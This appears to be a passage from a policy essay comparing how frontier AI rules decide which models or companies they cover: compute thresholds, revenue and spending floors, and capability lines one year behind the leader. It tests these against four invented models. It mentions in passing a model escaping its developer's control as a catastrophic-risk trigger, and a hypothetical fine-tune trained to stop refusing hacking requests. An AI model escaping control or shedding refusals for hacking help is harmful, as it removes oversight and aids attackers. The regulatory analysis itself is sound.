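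In October, Anthropic circulated a draft bill in Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes the bill's second trigger, which determines when the government may stop a model. The government could do so only if there were a foreseeable, imminent risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control would cause harm on the scale that SB 53 defines as catastrophic. An outside evaluator who found such a risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department. Test results would therefore help determine whether a model stayed on sale, but not whether the law covered its developer.

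### Sacks's objection to 10²⁵

David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former AI adviser to the Trump administration, has attacked Anthropic's plans several times. In August he accused its chief executive, Dario Amodei, of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue driving licences. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks accuses Anthropic's Dario Amodei of trying to create a DMV*, answered that licensing does not have to lead to the industry controlling its regulator, and that many industries do well under safety rules.

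24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes a post in which Sacks accepted that some of the October bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but warned that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, leading models take roughly 10²⁷ FLOP, so the proposed threshold is about 100 times too low to cover only those models. Sacks argued on 30 November that it would also cover developers of less capable systems, who would find the costs harder to absorb than the leading laboratories do.

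A fixed compliance cost generally burdens small companies more than large ones. If complying with a rule cost every company $5 million a year, a laboratory with $10 billion in revenue would pay 0.05 per cent of its revenue, and a start-up with $50 million would pay 10 per cent.

But under Anthropic's framework that start-up would pay nothing, even if it trained a model with 10²⁶ FLOP, because it earns only a tenth of the revenue floor. It would lose the exemption only if it spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research, which at 2024 prices is more than 140 times the cost of the chips for a 10²⁵ FLOP run. An objection to the 10²⁵ threshold that ignores these floors does not address the rule the framework proposes. Sacks was criticising the October bill, not the June framework, but an Anthropic spokesperson told reporters that the bill represents the framework's proposals.

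The word "eventually" is the stronger part of Sacks's claim. Almost any company that earns $500 million from AI could afford a 10²⁵ FLOP training run, so the compute condition would exclude very few such companies and the financial thresholds would decide nearly every case. A successful seller of AI software could then be placed in the same category as Anthropic because of a model well behind the frontier. That company would hardly be a small developer, though, and Anthropic proposes adjusting the $500 million for inflation.

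Sacks's figure of 10²⁷ also became outdated four days after he spoke, when Anthropic published its compute disclosure. By his own standard, the proposed threshold is less than ten times too low for the frontier Claude models below 10²⁶, and raising it to 10²⁶ would exempt them.

### What each side stands to gain

Anthropic can afford the duties it proposes better than most of its competitors can. When the framework came out, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted accusations that the company wanted strict rules to lock in its dominance. Critics on the safety side suspect a different motive. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, reports that under the October bill evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department would need a court order to stop a model. Hashim reads the bill as an attempt at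 self-protection by a company the government has already targeted. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the bill's language on overriding state laws. The 10²⁵ compute threshold does not obviously favour a company that trains as efficiently as Anthropic.

Under the blueprint, OpenAI would gain a single national rule in place of several state ones, and a government evaluator that could not delay a launch for long. The blueprint defines safety narrowly, leaving out privacy, fraud and lost jobs. Khan calls this definition both defensible and convenient for the companies that build frontier models.

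Sacks has invested in technology companies for years, and start-up investors benefit if regulation applies only to the largest laboratories. He also served an administration that mostly opposed AI rules until the spring of 2026. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan struck a political bargain. Obernolte had long wanted to override state AI laws and had failed for months to find a Democrat to join him. Trahan wanted more oversight and accepted the override to get it, partly because of Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability, according to Bullock.

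### Regulating the company instead of the model

If money is going to decide most cases anyway, lawmakers could apply frontier rules based on the company rather than the model. Dean Ball, the critic of compute thresholds, and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed this in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment. The rules would cover a company if, for example, its total yearly spending on AI research or on compute passed a certain amount, and would focus on its procedures and activities. They would keep some rules for particular models and uses, but give them less weight.

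Regulating companies by their spending avoids several problems with counting operations. A company that trained 16 models in a year, each with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would have no duties under the state laws. But at 2024 prices it would have spent about $1 billion on chips, so a spending threshold of that size would cover it. Nobody would have to decide whether synthetic training data counts, or which of two companies made a fine-tuned model. Auditors already know how to check spending. The duties could also cover work that is not tied to a single model, such as protecting research secrets or monitoring AI agents inside the laboratory.

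A spending threshold can miss a small firm with a strong model. Training DeepSeek-V3 took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would cost a little over $2 million at the same prices. DeepSeek certainly spent more than that on staff and experiments, but another firm could build on its published work and stay far below any spending threshold meant for the largest companies. If that firm then released the weights, anyone could use the model, and the firm's internal procedures would make no difference.

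Defenders of company-based rules can answer that a large laboratory will usually have reached the same ability first, so regulators will already know about the danger. That gives regulators some warning, but not much time. If the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, and computing prices stay the same, an ability that costs $1 billion in computing today will cost about $28 million in two years. A spending threshold therefore becomes outdated just as a compute threshold does.

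A trigger based only on the company can also cover companies it shouldn't. A car manufacturer might spend $1 billion a year on AI for driving and never build a model that could help anyone attack a network. Anthropic's clause avoids this by also including a criterion for the model.

### A line that moves with the frontier

The January 2026 paper *Frontier AI Auditing* sets its capability threshold one year behind the best general-purpose models, as measured on a broad set of benchmarks, and adds separate triggers for individual risks. None of these criteria depends on the developer's size or the compute it used.

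Suppose the best model scored 100 on such a set last December and the best now scores 115. The rule would cover every model that scores at least 100 today. Next December the threshold would be 115. Today's rule would cover a small firm's model that scored 104, however little it cost to train, but not a huge model that scored 90. The number of covered models would depend on how closely competitors follow the leader. China's proposed top-ten condition, by contrast, would leave out the eleventh-best model even if it were only a week behind.

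Erben and colleagues warn that developers cannot plan around a moving threshold, but the one-year delay reduces this problem. A developer planning a release for next December already knows that the threshold will be 115 and has to predict only its own model's score. It still cannot be certain of that score before training ends. Someone also has to decide whether unreleased models count when the threshold is set. If they did, a laboratory with a secret model far ahead of the rest could raise the threshold for every developer without the others knowing why.

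The main drawback is that a model can drop out of coverage while it is still dangerous. If GPT-6 Astra's November 2026 successor beats it on the chosen benchmarks, GPT-6 Astra will drop out by the end of 2027, even though it can still break into the same networks. A developer could keep the old safeguards running on a model hosted on its own servers, but an open-weight model would remain in circulation.

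The separate triggers are meant for cases like this. A fixed threshold for hacking would keep GPT-6 Astra covered for as long as its abilities remained dangerous. A threshold for biology could cover a specialised model such as Evo 2, which would score poorly on a broad set of benchmarks. However, each trigger needs its own test, which would face the same problems with elicitation and saturation as other capability tests.

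### Four invented models

The differences are easiest to see with particular models. None of these four exists, and the costs are for chips at 2024 prices:

- **The leader** took 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or about $56 million. It is the third-best model in the world. Its laboratory earns $10 billion a year from AI, spends $6 billion on research and has never trained a larger model.
- **The small firm's model** took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about $2.1 million. It ranks eighth in the world, a few months behind the best, and its weights are public. The firm earns $20 million a year and spends $60 million.
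- **The weak model** took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or about $21 million, and is two years behind the best. Its developer earns $200 million a year from AI and spends $300 million on research.
- **The fine-tune** took 10²² FLOP, or about $7,000. A two-person company trained the small firm's model to stop refusing requests for help with hacking. It kept its other abilities.

All four are general-purpose models with fewer than two trillion parameters. For the Chinese export list, assume that the developers are in China.

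| Rule | The leader | The small firm's model | The weak model | The fine-tune |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, strictest tier | Yes | Only if the Commission designates it | Yes, unless the provider rebuts the presumption | No |
| California, New York and Illinois | No | No | No | No |
| China, filing rules | If it is a public chatbot in China | Same | Same | Same |
| China, draft export list | Yes, as a top-ten model | Exempt, because the weights are public | No | Unclear |
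| US cyber test of June 2026 | If submitted and above the secret threshold | Same | Very unlikely | Same as the small firm's model |
| Great American AI Act draft and FRONTIER Act | No | No | No | No |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Probably | Unclear | No | Unclear |
| Anthropic's framework | Yes | No | No | No |
| Company spending above $1 billion a year | Yes | No | No | No |
| Within a year of the best | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

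The rules with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations cover none of the four, partly because of the numbers chosen here. They would all cover the leader if training it had taken 2 × 10²⁶ operations. But after Anthropic's disclosure, a frontier model trained with 8 × 10²⁵ operations is an ordinary case.

Sacks has the weak model in mind. The EU's presumption covers it, although its provider would have a good argument for an exemption. Anthropic's floors exempt it because its developer is below both. If the same developer spent $1.2 billion a year on research, Anthropic's clause would also cover the model, even though it is weak.

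Only the relative line covers all three strong models and leaves out the weak one. It would still be hard to enforce against the fine-tune. A regulator would have to learn that the model existed, test it and find the two people who made it, and the weights might have spread by then. The government's cyber test has a similar weakness, because a company that sells help with hacking is unlikely to volunteer for it.

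Anthropic's clause doesn't cover the small firm's model because the firm has too little money and the model took too little compute. Even if a company with $600 million in AI revenue bought the firm, the model would still be below the 10²⁵ compute threshold. If Congress replaced that threshold with the capability threshold Anthropic suggests but kept the floors on company size, the small firm's model and the fine-tune would both remain exempt. A capability threshold would cover them only if it applied regardless of company size, and Sacks's complaint about the burden on small developers would then be justified.
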